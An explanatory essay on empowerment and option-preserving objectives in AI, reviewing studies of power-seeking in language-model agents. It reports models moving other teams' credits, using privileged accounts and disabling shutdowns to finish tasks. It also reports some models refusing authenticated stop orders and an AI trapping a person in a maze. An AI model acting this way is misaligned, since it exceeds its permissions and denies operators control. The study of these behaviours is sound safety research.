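A machine that gains options may or may not leave the people around it with fewer. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) examined this in *Instrumental convergence* by extending POWER, the measure of how well an agent could do on average over many goals, to two agents in a maze of 31 squares. One agent represents a person and the other a powerful AI.

Harris and simonsdsuo first train the person on many random reward functions, as if the AI did not yet exist. They then freeze the person's policies and train the AI, also on many reward functions, to do as well as it can given those policies. The person's POWER in a given arrangement is how well the frozen policies do on average once the AI is also acting. This set-up heavily favours the AI, because the person never adapts to it. Harris and simonsdsuo chose it because they expect powerful AIs to learn much faster than people.

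In these experiments the two agents' goals were independent, so neither aimed to help or harm the other. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated both agents' POWER in every possible arrangement and then correlated the results. A negative correlation means that arrangements that give the AI more POWER tend to give the person less.

| How far ahead the agents look | They can share a square | They can't share a square |
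|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even those in the left-hand column, where the agents can share a square and so can't block each other. The left-hand correlations are negative because of how the experiment defines goals. The maze has 961 arrangements of the two agents, and each agent gets a separate random reward for each arrangement. The person's goal might be to stand in a certain square while the AI is in a particular corner, so the AI can prevent this just by leaving that corner. If each agent's reward depended only on its own square, the correlation would be zero. The left-hand column is therefore weak evidence about agents whose goals don't involve each other.

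The right-hand column is more informative because it shows what happens when one agent can block the other's path. Blocking slightly reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, since both were worse off when they stood next to each other, but it made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The AI's POWER was highest when the person was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to seal the exit. Harris and simonsdsuo report that this advantage appeared quite suddenly as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9.

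The agents in the maze pursue particular rewards, and POWER only measures how well placed they are. A machine built to maximise its own POWER would head for the squares from which it could trap the person. An empowerment maximiser whose sensors register where people are might do the same, because being able to hold someone in place or let them go gives it more outcomes to choose from. It would seek this ability even if its objective gave it no reason to use it.

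When an AI and a person share goals, the AI's power can benefit the person too. On a smaller, three-by-three grid, the same researchers found that when both agents had identical goals, every arrangement was exactly as good for one as for the other. The person did slightly better with the AI in the central square than by standing there themselves. With independent goals, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. It rose to zero only when their rewards were moderately similar, with a correlation of about 0.2. A machine that values only its own options has no such goal in common with people, so its freedom of movement doesn't benefit them unless it happens to need their help.

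An agent can often gain options without reducing anyone else's, for example by getting a good map or learning a new language. But when it acquires land, electricity or the authority to give orders, it tends to leave less for others. An option-preserving objective doesn't distinguish between these two ways of gaining options, so the agent will take whichever is easier.

### Language models with nothing to do

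Experiments on language models can show whether capable systems start gathering options when nobody gives them a task, and whether systems with a task take more control than it requires. They can't show directly how an empowerment maximiser would behave, because language models aren't empowerment maximisers.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models from four companies that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model could store notes in a permanent memory and send messages to a human operator. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time, and the model's final message from one cycle became its starting point for the next.

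The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the model set itself a project and worked through it. One run of OpenAI's o3 began by planning a broad knowledge base and soon narrowed to designing a new search algorithm inspired by ants, although it could not run the code it wrote. In four runs, the model did experiments on itself, such as trying to predict its own next action, which it got wrong. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

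No model asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after the session ended. This counts against the claim that an intelligent agent without a known goal will prepare for any goal by seeking power. The o3 run is especially hard to reconcile with that claim, because the model started with something broadly useful and then gave it up for a narrow interest.

But the experiment gave the models little opportunity to gather power. They had a notebook and someone to write to, and ten cycles may be too short for longer-term plans to develop. The instructions also described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", which is close to a task. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training, and models with different training and wider access might behave differently.

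### Gaining control in order to finish a task

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much control language models gain while they work. Ordinary empowerment measures the most control an agent could have. Their version, effective empowerment, uses the actions the agent takes, so a door that the agent could open but never notices doesn't raise its score. They trained a neural network on records of an agent's behaviour to estimate how much knowing the agent's actions improves predictions of a later observation. The network also learned to treat different descriptions of the same situation as roughly equivalent.

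Agents with higher effective empowerment usually did better at their tasks. In a small puzzle with movable boxes, researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step from a model's prompt, and its empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. Its rewards fell too. On three of four kinds of simulated website, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth was a shopping site, where Song and colleagues suspect that success depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

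Useless control sometimes raised a model's score on this measure. One model left the simulated version of Reddit for the real one in 40% of its attempts, which raised its score without helping with the task. In a customer-service test that every model nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands that produced varied error messages. As with the tiles in room A, the result depends on which differences the measure counts.

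Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its work. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Typing valid login details had an estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The method identified the step that gave the agent access to much more of the site, although nobody had labelled logging in as important.

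This could be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show why an agent seeks access. GPT-4o needed to log in to do its job, and an agent that collected passwords for their own sake would have produced the same jump. Song and colleagues therefore say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking. To tell the two apart, experimenters need a task in which extra control is available but unnecessary.

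### When the extra control is no use

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built such a situation into a larger test. They gave ten models seven kinds of office work on a simulated computer system. Each job had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent facing a budget shortfall could scale back its services and ask for more money, or move credits from another team's account. Other shortcuts involved disabling a scheduled shutdown or using someone else's privileged account.

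Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran every job under eight conditions, three times for each model, for a total of 1,680 attempts. A program checked the state of the system afterwards, so the result rarely depended on anyone's interpretation of the model's reasons. Models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. The table gives approximate counts for six of the conditions, with 210 attempts in each.

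| Condition | Attempts in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is the best evidence here on whether these models value control for its own sake. An agent that did would have no reason to leave credits or running time alone just because the job didn't need them. The models almost always did so, even with permission to take them, and took far more when they couldn't finish the job any other way, as an agent would if it treated power as a means.

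The records of individual attempts fit this reading. A later review confirmed 83 cases as shortcuts towards the task, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official procedure first. GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after scaling back services, so it took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, but reported it and left the job unfinished.

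Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models and a blocked procedure, shortcuts fell from 13 in 18 attempts to 4 in 18 when the researchers either reminded the models of the rules or gave them an approved way to report the problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user's wishes.

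Wording can have an even larger effect in tests that depend less on a realistic setting. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports results on InstrumentalEval, a set of tests for behaviour such as avoiding shutdown and self-replication. One version of the open model Qwen3-30B showed this behaviour in 81.69% of cases when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in 2.82% when the addition discouraged it. A single rate from such a test therefore reflects the prompt as much as the model.

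### Taking more than the task needs

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether models would take more control than a task required. An agent asked to set up secure remote logins, for example, might also add its own key so that it could get back in later. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ten ordinary maintenance jobs in a row, with up to 25 turns for each job. Across 2,800 tasks, a language model judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. After correcting for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated each model's rate of power-seeking at between 0 and 5.56%.

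Even the highest figure, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably overstates how much the model sought power. The model could see the names of later jobs and often started on them without instructions, guessing what they involved. Azarm and colleagues think much of this was confusion rather than strategy. But the figures may also miss some cases, because they told the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice, and people checked only a sample of the cases the judge had marked harmless.

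In half of the runs, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. If models placed a high value on staying switched on, this warning should have produced more power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks when the threat was the only change and 14 of 700 when there was no threat, though these counts are too small to establish that the threat made models behave better. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat openly by checking its pass rate, announcing that it was slightly below the threshold and going back to repair earlier jobs.

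Azarm and colleagues left a more troubling result out of the power-seeking score. During some runs, they sent the model a security alert with an order to abandon its work and a code that the original instructions had given as proof of authenticity. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Claude's stated reason was that an attacker could have copied the code, while GPT-5.2 responded with a request for a signed message, which the system had no way to provide. Neither model argued that it needed to keep going.

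Some suspicion was reasonable because the alert reached Claude as an ordinary user message. Judging by its stated reasons, Claude seems to have been mistaken about who was giving the order, which is a different problem from valuing its continued operation. But the result is the same for an operator who urgently needs the machine to stop.

Power-seeking was also more common in longer tasks. The rate was 8.7% in tasks of 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those of five or fewer, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the task. Gemini's confusion may again explain part of the increase. But the longest run in the study was only ten short jobs, and Azarm and colleagues point out that an agent working for days or weeks would have more time to turn small gains in control into a lasting advantage.

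## Where the rule fails once there is a goal

In Gallow's example, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She could first make herself more intelligent, develop new technology or stockpile resources, and any of these would enable her to do more. But as Gallow points out, they would also delay the milk, so it would be irrational for her to do any of them.

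Gallow proves more generally that, in a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. So whatever an option-preserving objective recommends, some goals are better served by a different act. The proof doesn't show how much an agent with such a goal would lose by keeping its options open anyway, but in Two Doors the loss is easy to calculate.

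### When the agent knows its goal

Suppose the agent knows what all four rooms are worth before it leaves the junction, and doesn't discount the future. It should go straight to the best room, which is worth 0.8 on average. If it always goes right and then takes the best room there, it gets 0.75 on average, a loss of 0.05. The loss is small because the best room is on the right three times in four. In the remaining quarter of cases, A is the best room and going right loses 0.2 on average, the average gap between the best and second best of four draws.

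The empowerment maximiser that never leaves the junction does much worse. It loses the whole 0.8, because the junction is worth 0. Giving it the rooms' values wouldn't help, because its objective doesn't include them.

As with the rooms, achieving many ordinary goals means doing something irreversible. Someone who posts a letter can't get it back out of the box, and a cook can't uncook an egg. Gallow's most extreme example is a Sia whose only goal is to end her own existence. If she gets the chance, she has no reason to preserve herself, even though ending her existence would leave her with no options.

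Even an agent that will eventually choose a room can lose a lot by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps late is worth only 35% of its on-time value. An agent that already knows which room is best gains nothing from the delay.

### When the agent knows part of its goal

Suppose instead that one room is worth 1 and the other three are worth nothing. The agent assigns probability p to A being the valuable room and divides the remaining probability equally among B, C and D.

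If the agent will learn which room is valuable just after going through a door, the left door succeeds with probability p. The right door succeeds with probability 1 − p, because from the corridor the agent can enter whichever of the three rooms is valuable. It should therefore go left when p is above 1/2.

If it will never find out, going right means guessing among B, C and D. That succeeds with probability only (1 − p)/3, so it should go left when p is above 1/4. If it has an even chance of finding out, the threshold is 2/5.

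At p = 0.45, for example, A is more than twice as likely to be the valuable room as any other. An agent that expects to find out in the corridor which room is valuable should still go right, while one that expects to learn nothing should go left. An agent that prefers the door with more rooms behind it would go right in both cases, and even at p = 0.9, where it would miss the valuable room nine times in ten.

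Staying at the junction can also be the best choice for a while. Suppose the agent can wait there until it learns which room is valuable, but the delay reduces its reward by 0.2. Waiting guarantees it 0.8, provided it then goes to that room. This is better than choosing either door immediately when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, even if the agent would also learn which room is valuable after going through a door.

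### Paying to keep doors open

Keeping options open also takes effort that the agent could have spent on its goal. A dishwashing robot that maintains a full set of gardening tools has less time for the dishes. People sometimes make the same mistake, even when playing for money.

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, studied this with a computer game a little like Two Doors, except that players could move between its three rooms. Each click inside a room paid a few cents, drawn at random. Clicking on the door to another room moved the player there but paid nothing. In most versions, players had 100 clicks. For some players, all three doors stayed available. For others, a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and disappeared after 15 such clicks, unless they clicked on it before then, which restored it to full size.

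In the first experiment, with 157 people, the threat of losing doors raised the average number of switches from 7.5 to 16.7. Every room paid 3 cents a click on average, so players would have earned most by choosing one room and staying there. Players whose doors stayed available earned 8% less than they would have that way, and those with shrinking doors earned 14% less. Shin and Ariely note that these losses don't prove anyone was irrational, because the players had to explore to learn what the rooms paid.

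In a second experiment, the researchers gave some players a practice game and told others that all the rooms had the same average payoff. Both groups switched less often than players without this information, but the extra switching caused by the threat of disappearance didn't clearly shrink. Players with shrinking doors were also more likely to visit a room for a single click and go straight back, using three clicks to learn very little. A third experiment added a visible fee of 3 cents per switch for some players. Averaged over players with and without the fee, the threat still raised the number of switches from about 5 to about 13.

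The last experiment tested whether players kept doors open because they valued flexibility or because they simply disliked losing things. Some players could bring back a vanished door at no charge, with one click that also took them into the room. Entering through an ordinary door also took one click, so these players lost no flexibility when a door vanished. They still switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never vanished and 12.8 for those who couldn't bring doors back. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss played a larger part than a desire for flexibility. The groups were small, with 91 people across five conditions, but a desire for flexibility can't easily explain why players would work to save doors they could restore so easily.

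People give up options more readily when they can see that some are worse. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people a version with nine doors. Players kept about four to six options in use when every room paid the same on average, but only one to three when some rooms paid five times as much as others. Having more doors did not in itself make players much more willing to give some up.

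Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, defend the habit of keeping options open. They told students that slot machines would pay more with use in one imaginary casino, less in another, and the same in a third. In fact, none of the machines changed with use. The threat of losing rooms increased switching overall, most of all where students expected payouts to fall. This makes sense, because someone whose machine is getting worse will soon need another.

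Some extra switching remained even where students expected their machine to improve. Neth and colleagues suggest that this may be sensible too, since outside the laboratory nobody can guarantee that a good option will stay good. This plausibly explains why people have the habit, but it doesn't justify paying to keep a door available in a game where the player knows that all the rooms pay the same. Engineers who know what a robot is for don't need to copy the habit.

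### When a shorter menu is better

Some options do harm even if they take no effort to keep and the agent never uses them. An unused option can still affect what other people do, how hard it is to stick to a plan, or how long it takes to choose. The usual argument that an extra option can't hurt, because the agent can leave it unused, doesn't account for these effects.

Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, studied the first of these effects in negotiations and the nuclear arms race. He explained why it can help to limit one's own alternatives, or, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences put it in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), "literally to burn one's bridges".

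Suppose an army holds an island with a bridge to the mainland, and an enemy fleet is deciding whether to attack. Keeping the island in peace is worth 10 to the defenders. If the fleet attacks, retreating across the bridge is worth 4 to the defenders and fighting is worth 2. The enemy wants the island, but not enough to fight for it. While the bridge stands, the enemy can predict that the defenders will retreat, so the fleet attacks and the defenders get 4. If the defenders burn the bridge, the enemy can see that they would have to fight, so the fleet stays away and the defenders get 10.

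An agent that maximised its open options would never burn the bridge. Burning it is risky, though, because it helps only if the enemy commanders find out in time and believe the defenders can't escape another way. Gallow's resolute Sia also gained from commitment when the predictor rewarded her for sticking to her plan.

Temptation is another reason to prefer a shorter menu. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but who will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. They give the value of a menu A as

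U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y in A.

Here u is how good she judges a dish to be in the morning, and v is how tempting it is at lunchtime. She orders the dish with the highest total of u and v. Exercising self-control makes her worse off by the difference in v between the most tempting dish on the menu and the one she orders.

Say the vegetarian dish has a u of 5 and a v of 0, while the hamburger has 2 for both. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 5. If the menu has both, she still orders the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger subtracts 2, so the menu is worth 3. She would therefore give up as much as 2 to remove a dish she wasn't going to order. If the hamburger's v were 4, she would give in and order it, and the longer menu would be worth 2, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

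In Kreps's model of the diner, adding dishes to a menu never makes it worse. Gul and Pesendorfer instead assume that combining two menus gives one that is no better than the better original and no worse than the worse one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation Driven Preferences* that this assumption excludes some plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves acknowledge one such case, in which temptation builds up as the menu gets longer and the combined menu is worse than either original.

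A machine that always maximised the same utility function could safely leave the hamburger on the menu, because it would have no cravings. But a machine whose later choices might depart from its present goal would sometimes have a reason to restrict them in advance, as the diner does.

Choosing from a long menu can also take a lot of work, and Gallow notes that it isn't irrational to prefer a curated list for that reason. Since each extra room adds less than the one before, an agent that loses 0.02 for each room it inspects should stop at six. Extra rooms do no harm if the agent can ignore them without losing anything, but they do if it has to inspect them all or take time to work out which ones to ignore.

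Psychologists have looked for a stronger effect called choice overload, in which more options make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of virtually zero, although some experiments had found strong overload and others the opposite. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) found that offering people more charities to choose from increased donations and improved the donors' experience. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general preference for short menus. A longer menu is a problem mainly when the extra options need examining and are unlikely to be chosen. An agent that already knows what it wants is unlikely to choose most of them.

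Gallow also mentions that people who have more options than those around them may provoke resentment and competition. It is not irrational to count that as a reason to have fewer options.

### Combining empowerment with a task

Several researchers have tried to keep the advantages of empowerment in agents that have something to do. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, keep the usual definition but count only the ways of acting that serve the task well enough:

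E(s) = max I(A; S′), taken over all choices of p(a) for which the average of Q(s, a) is at least Q̄.

A is a sequence of actions starting in state s, and S′ is the state it leads to. Q(s, a) is the agent's expected total reward if it carries out a and then acts as well as possible. Q̄ is the lowest average Q the designer will accept, so raising it leaves the agent fewer ways to spread its actions across different outcomes.

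In their experiments, Catenacci Volpi and Polani control the balance between empowerment and reward with a weight, μ, instead of choosing a separate minimum for every state. The agent moves towards states where empowerment plus μ times expected reward is high. When μ is 0, the agent maximises empowerment and ignores the task. When μ is very large, it behaves like an ordinary agent that maximises reward.

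In grid tests of the method, the agent lost 1 point for every step until it reached a goal square. On a nine-by-nine grid, looking two steps ahead with μ at 0, the agent had 1.93 bits of empowerment on average and gave up 1.78 points of reward. As μ rose, both figures fell towards 0. The trade-off was gradual because from many squares the agent could go in either of two directions and do about equally well.

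An agent pursuing pure empowerment would lose more than 1.78 points in the long run. That figure assumes that the agent spreads its actions for two steps and then heads for the goal as efficiently as it can. An agent that kept μ at 0 would never choose to enter the goal square, because it could not leave again, so it would keep losing a point at every step.

Small positive weights didn't always solve this. On another grid, the shortest way to the goal was through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options, and the way around was much longer. With the weight μ at 0.03, the agent stopped at the tunnel entrance. At 0.04 it stopped one square inside, and at 0.17 it went through to the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that an agent with a low μ acts as if its present goal might soon be replaced. That is reasonable if the goal often changes, but if it doesn't, the agent has failed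 at its task.

To test whether this caution could help, they moved the goal to a random square after the agent had taken between five and eight steps. By then, an agent with μ at 0.03 had started on a longer route with more options, while a reward-maximising agent had headed for the tunnel. Over 10,000 simulations, the cautious agent did no worse than the reward-maximising agent after the goal moved, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for the method because the goal moved in every trial. If the goal had stayed in place, the cautious agent would have gained nothing from taking the longer route.

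In another experiment, the agent could reach one goal through squares with an extra penalty, or a second goal through squares where it often slipped. With μ at 10.2, it chose the slippery route, which gave more reward on average. At 6.7, it accepted the penalty to keep control of its movements. In both cases it first walked up the middle of the grid and put off choosing between the goals until it had to. This delay did little harm because the middle was on the way to both. Keeping options open is a good way to choose between routes that serve the goal almost equally well.

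### Adding a bonus for empowerment

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, combine the two aims in a single score. Their agent maximises

the expected sum of γᵗ [α R(sₜ, aₜ) + β log (p(aₜ|sₜ₊₁, sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ))] over all times t.

R is the reward, and α and β are the weights on reward and empowerment. π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and p(aₜ|sₜ₊₁, sₜ) is the probability an observer would give to that action after seeing the next state. The logarithm is large when the next state makes an otherwise unpredictable action easy to identify. Its average over actions and next states is the mutual information between them. With β at 0 the agent maximises only reward, and with α at 0 it maximises only the sum of future empowerment.

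The difficulty is that p depends on how the agent behaves, and the best behaviour depends on p. Leibfried and colleagues prove that each state still has exactly one best value, and that repeatedly updating estimates of these values will find them. They then tested two learning methods on simulated robots. One learned to maximise the combined score directly. The other learned empowerment separately and added it as a bonus to the rewards of soft actor-critic, a standard method that already encourages robots to vary their actions.

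Both methods learned faster at first on tasks such as balancing a pendulum. Results were mixed on harder tasks. The direct method learned to control a four-legged robot faster at the start, and the bonus helped soft actor-critic with a hopping robot and a humanoid. But the direct method did not consistently outperform soft actor-critic by the end of training, and the bonus didn't always help. Leibfried and colleagues explain that the two parts of the score can conflict, because a task may give high rewards in states with little empowerment. They suggest changing the balance between reward and empowerment during training.

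This suggestion fits the results well. At the start of training, the robot has a goal but hasn't learned how to achieve it, so states where it can affect a lot are good places to learn. Once it can walk, a permanent bonus for control can only distract it from the goal.

Two Doors shows how much an agent might lose from a permanent empowerment bonus. Suppose the agent knows all four worths, has to go through one of the doors, and adds 0.1 to its score for each bit of empowerment it has on the other side. The corridor has 1.58 bits and room A has none, so the agent goes left only if A is better than every room on the right by at least 0.158. This happens about one time in eight, but going left is the better choice one time in four. The agent loses 0.009 on average, much less than the 0.05 lost by always going right. The loss is small because the agent makes mistakes only when the best rooms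 on each side are nearly equal. But a bonus of 0.64 per bit would send it right every time.

### Penalising empowerment instead

Some people interested in AI safety have suggested making an agent with a task minimise its empowerment instead. They hope this would give the agent less reason to gather resources or control that could have large effects on the world.

The obvious objection to penalising empowerment is that an agent needs some control to do anything useful. In Two Doors, an agent that only minimised its empowerment would always go left, losing 0.3 on average if it knew the worths. If it instead pursued reward with a penalty of 0.1 per bit of empowerment, it would lose only 0.013. But a machine that is switched off has no empowerment, so if the penalty were large enough compared with the reward for its task, the machine would do best by switching itself off.

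Low empowerment doesn't guarantee low impact either. A household robot that floods the kitchen and ruins its own motors would score well on the penalty, because it has greatly reduced its control over the future and the penalty doesn't count the damage it has already done.

A more practical version would penalise control over most features of the future but exempt those that matter to the task. A dishwashing robot could have full control over the plates but be penalised for any control over the front door or the owner's bank account. Its designers would have to choose which features to exempt, much as the designers of an empowerment maximiser must choose which outcomes its sensors should tell apart. That seems manageable for washing dishes, but it would be much harder for a robot that runs the whole household, because it may sometimes need to open the front door or pay a bill.

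## Preserving people's options instead of the agent's own

A household robot that doesn't know what its owner wants can still try to keep her options open instead of its own. An AI with a human-empowerment objective aims to protect or increase what people can achieve, without guessing their goals.

In Two Doors, suppose the owner stands at the junction and the robot must open one of the doors for her. She knows what each room is worth to her, but the robot doesn't. It should open the right door, which is worth 3/4 to her on average, compared with 1/2 for the left. An agent that keeps its own options open gains only if it later learns what to use them for. Here the robot doesn't need to learn this, because the owner already knows her goal and makes the final choice.

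But once she enters room B she can't leave, so a robot whose only objective is to preserve her options would favor her staying in the corridor. The hard part of designing such a robot is getting it to let her enter the room.

The main alternative is for the AI to work out what people want. The usual framework for this is an assistance game, in which the AI starts out unsure of a person's utility function and learns about it from what she does. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that people's goals change, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify them.

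### Penalties for closing off possibilities

The early proposals added a penalty to the reward for an ordinary task. A robot carrying a box across a room will break a vase in its way if its reward doesn't penalize breaking it. Researchers wanted one general penalty that would cover the vase and everything else the designers forgot.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018. It compares the present state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

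penalty = the average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s)).

R(x, s) measures how easily the world can get from x to s, and falls with the number of steps needed. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty for losing reachability is large. In small grid environments, the penalty discouraged irreversible damage, but the results depended on the baseline state used for comparison. A robot that compares the present with the starting state has an incentive to undo or prevent changes it did not cause.

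Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, measures how an action changes the robot's ability to achieve goals rather than its ability to reach states. The robot has a list of extra reward functions, and it is penalized when an action changes how well it could do on them compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the robot from acquiring power. In gridworld tests, the penalty made the robot cautious but still effective, even when the researchers generated the extra reward functions at random.

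Later in 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried rewarding the robot for remaining able to do possible future tasks. On its own, this reward can lead the robot to interfere with people. If someone is about to eat the last piece of sushi, for example, the robot has a reason to stop them, because eating it would make any later task involving that sushi impossible. They therefore stopped rewarding the robot for tasks that would have become impossible anyway if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. They proved that, in deterministic environments, this change removes the incentive to interfere.

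All these methods track what the robot could do or which states remain possible, so they can miss a loss to someone else. If the robot locks the kitchen and keeps the key, it can still get in as easily as before, but the owner now needs its help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point, that a state may remain accessible only because other agents or outside forces bring it about.

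### Assistance through empowerment

Measuring the owner's influence would detect the problem with the locked kitchen. In 2017, Salge and Polani suggested empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Their robot would look after its own empowerment and a human partner's, and would stay responsive to what the partner does. The robot would have a reason to keep the partner safe without having to understand a word like "harm". They supported the idea with small proof-of-principle scenarios.

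Du and colleagues applied empowerment to shared control in 2020. Calculating it exactly was too slow while someone was using the system, so they estimated it from how widely the outcomes of random action sequences spread. In a simulated lunar landing, a copilot trained with this estimate as a bonus helped people control the craft. When the bonus was too large, the copilot took over from the person and hovered, because landing would have left the craft with fewer directions to move in. The corridor problem had thus appeared in one of the first practical tests.

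Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques published a related method in 2022, in which an assistant maximises the number of states another agent can reach. The assistant opened a door for the other agent. When it planned far enough ahead, it also moved aside so that the agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked the tunnel because entering appeared to reduce the other agent's choices.

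In 2024, Myers and colleagues made such methods practical in larger environments. Their assistant learns which future states tend to follow a person's actions and uses this to estimate how much those actions affect the future. It outperformed earlier methods on artificial tests and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

### Whether people want more than power

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes this objective for superintelligent machines. Cannell's argument rests on instrumental convergence. People have different final goals, and may want different things in a thousand years, but nearly all of them would benefit from health, knowledge and wealth, so an AI could help everyone without a detailed model of human values. He also thinks the objective would need little new technology, because a selfish machine would predict the future, find itself in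 the prediction and estimate its own empowerment, and an altruistic machine would do the same calculation for somebody else.

The strongest objection comes from a commenter who compares a person's values to water running downhill. Different values start on different slopes, but if they flow far enough they all reach the same ocean. An AI whose only objective is a person's power gives no weight to what she would use it for, and favours outcomes in which she doesn't use it up. If the AI could persuade or rewrite her into wanting power for its own sake, she would end up the same whether she began as an ordinary person, a sadist or a paperclip maximiser.

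Cannell replies that, for almost any values, the best long-term plan converges on the plan that maximises empowerment as the discount factor approaches 1. He accepts that people also have short-term preferences, which is why his title includes "(almost)", and suggests that the AI learn those preferences directly.

The convergence he relies on holds for the early part of a plan but not the end. In Two Doors, a very patient person who loves room B can wait at the junction for years and lose little. She still gets nothing unless she eventually goes in, which a machine that maximises her options would always rank below waiting. With more patience she could wait longer, but waiting forever still wouldn't be a good plan. So the argument supports protecting people's options while they are gathering means, but not once they want to use those means.

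Commenters give several examples of people who knowingly reduce their options, including tourists who take a submarine to the bottom of the sea and environmentalists who tie themselves to trees. Cannell says that the submarine trip converts money into social influence, since it makes a good story. That may be true of some tourists, but others just want to see the bottom of the sea. Cannell also argues that the landing game is too short, and that a copilot with limited fuel and years of life to plan for would land. Such a copilot would land to avoid a crash, but with unlimited fuel it would have no reason to land, whatever the pilot wanted.

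Another commenter imagines someone who has lived for five hundred years and no longer wants to live. Cannell agrees that an AI maximising her empowerment would object to her dying, and argues that any well-aligned AI would also prevent her death. The commenter adds that an empowerment-maximising AI would object to any reduction in her empowerment, however small. The design has failed if she must overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she has good reason to want.

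Another objection is that empowerment, as a measure, counts all the differences a person's actions can make, including those she could never make on purpose. Suppose the AI puts her in front of a box that encrypts whatever she does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Her empowerment is enormous because every action leads to a different universe, but she has no idea which action leads to which universe.

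Someone also asked whether the AI would spend Monday gathering resources for a person to use from Tuesday on, or brainwashing her so that she gathers more for herself. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI would find it easier to make the wealth itself. But the objective would still permit brainwashing if that were easier.

A comment on *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a reply to Cannell's post, accepts that the proposal leaves open how to account for people's concern for others and their discounting of the future, and how an AI serving many people should combine their interests. The reply itself would have an AI maximise the diversity of states in the universe. That would bring back the problem of the noisy room, which scored well on some measures because of variety that nobody controlled.

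### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham start from goals rather than actions. For each goal g a person might have, they define her capability C(g), which is roughly the probability that she would attain it if she tried, discounted for delay. The calculation uses a model of how she would behave with that goal, including her mistakes and what she expects from others, and it takes account of what the robot will do. Her power in bits is

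I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all her possible goals.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals she can attain reliably. With ζ at 2, two goals she is certain to attain if she tries give her 1 bit of power, while four goals she can attain half the time give her 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements, including that adding a goal she can't reach must not change her power, and that her power over two unrelated matters must equal the sum of her power over each.

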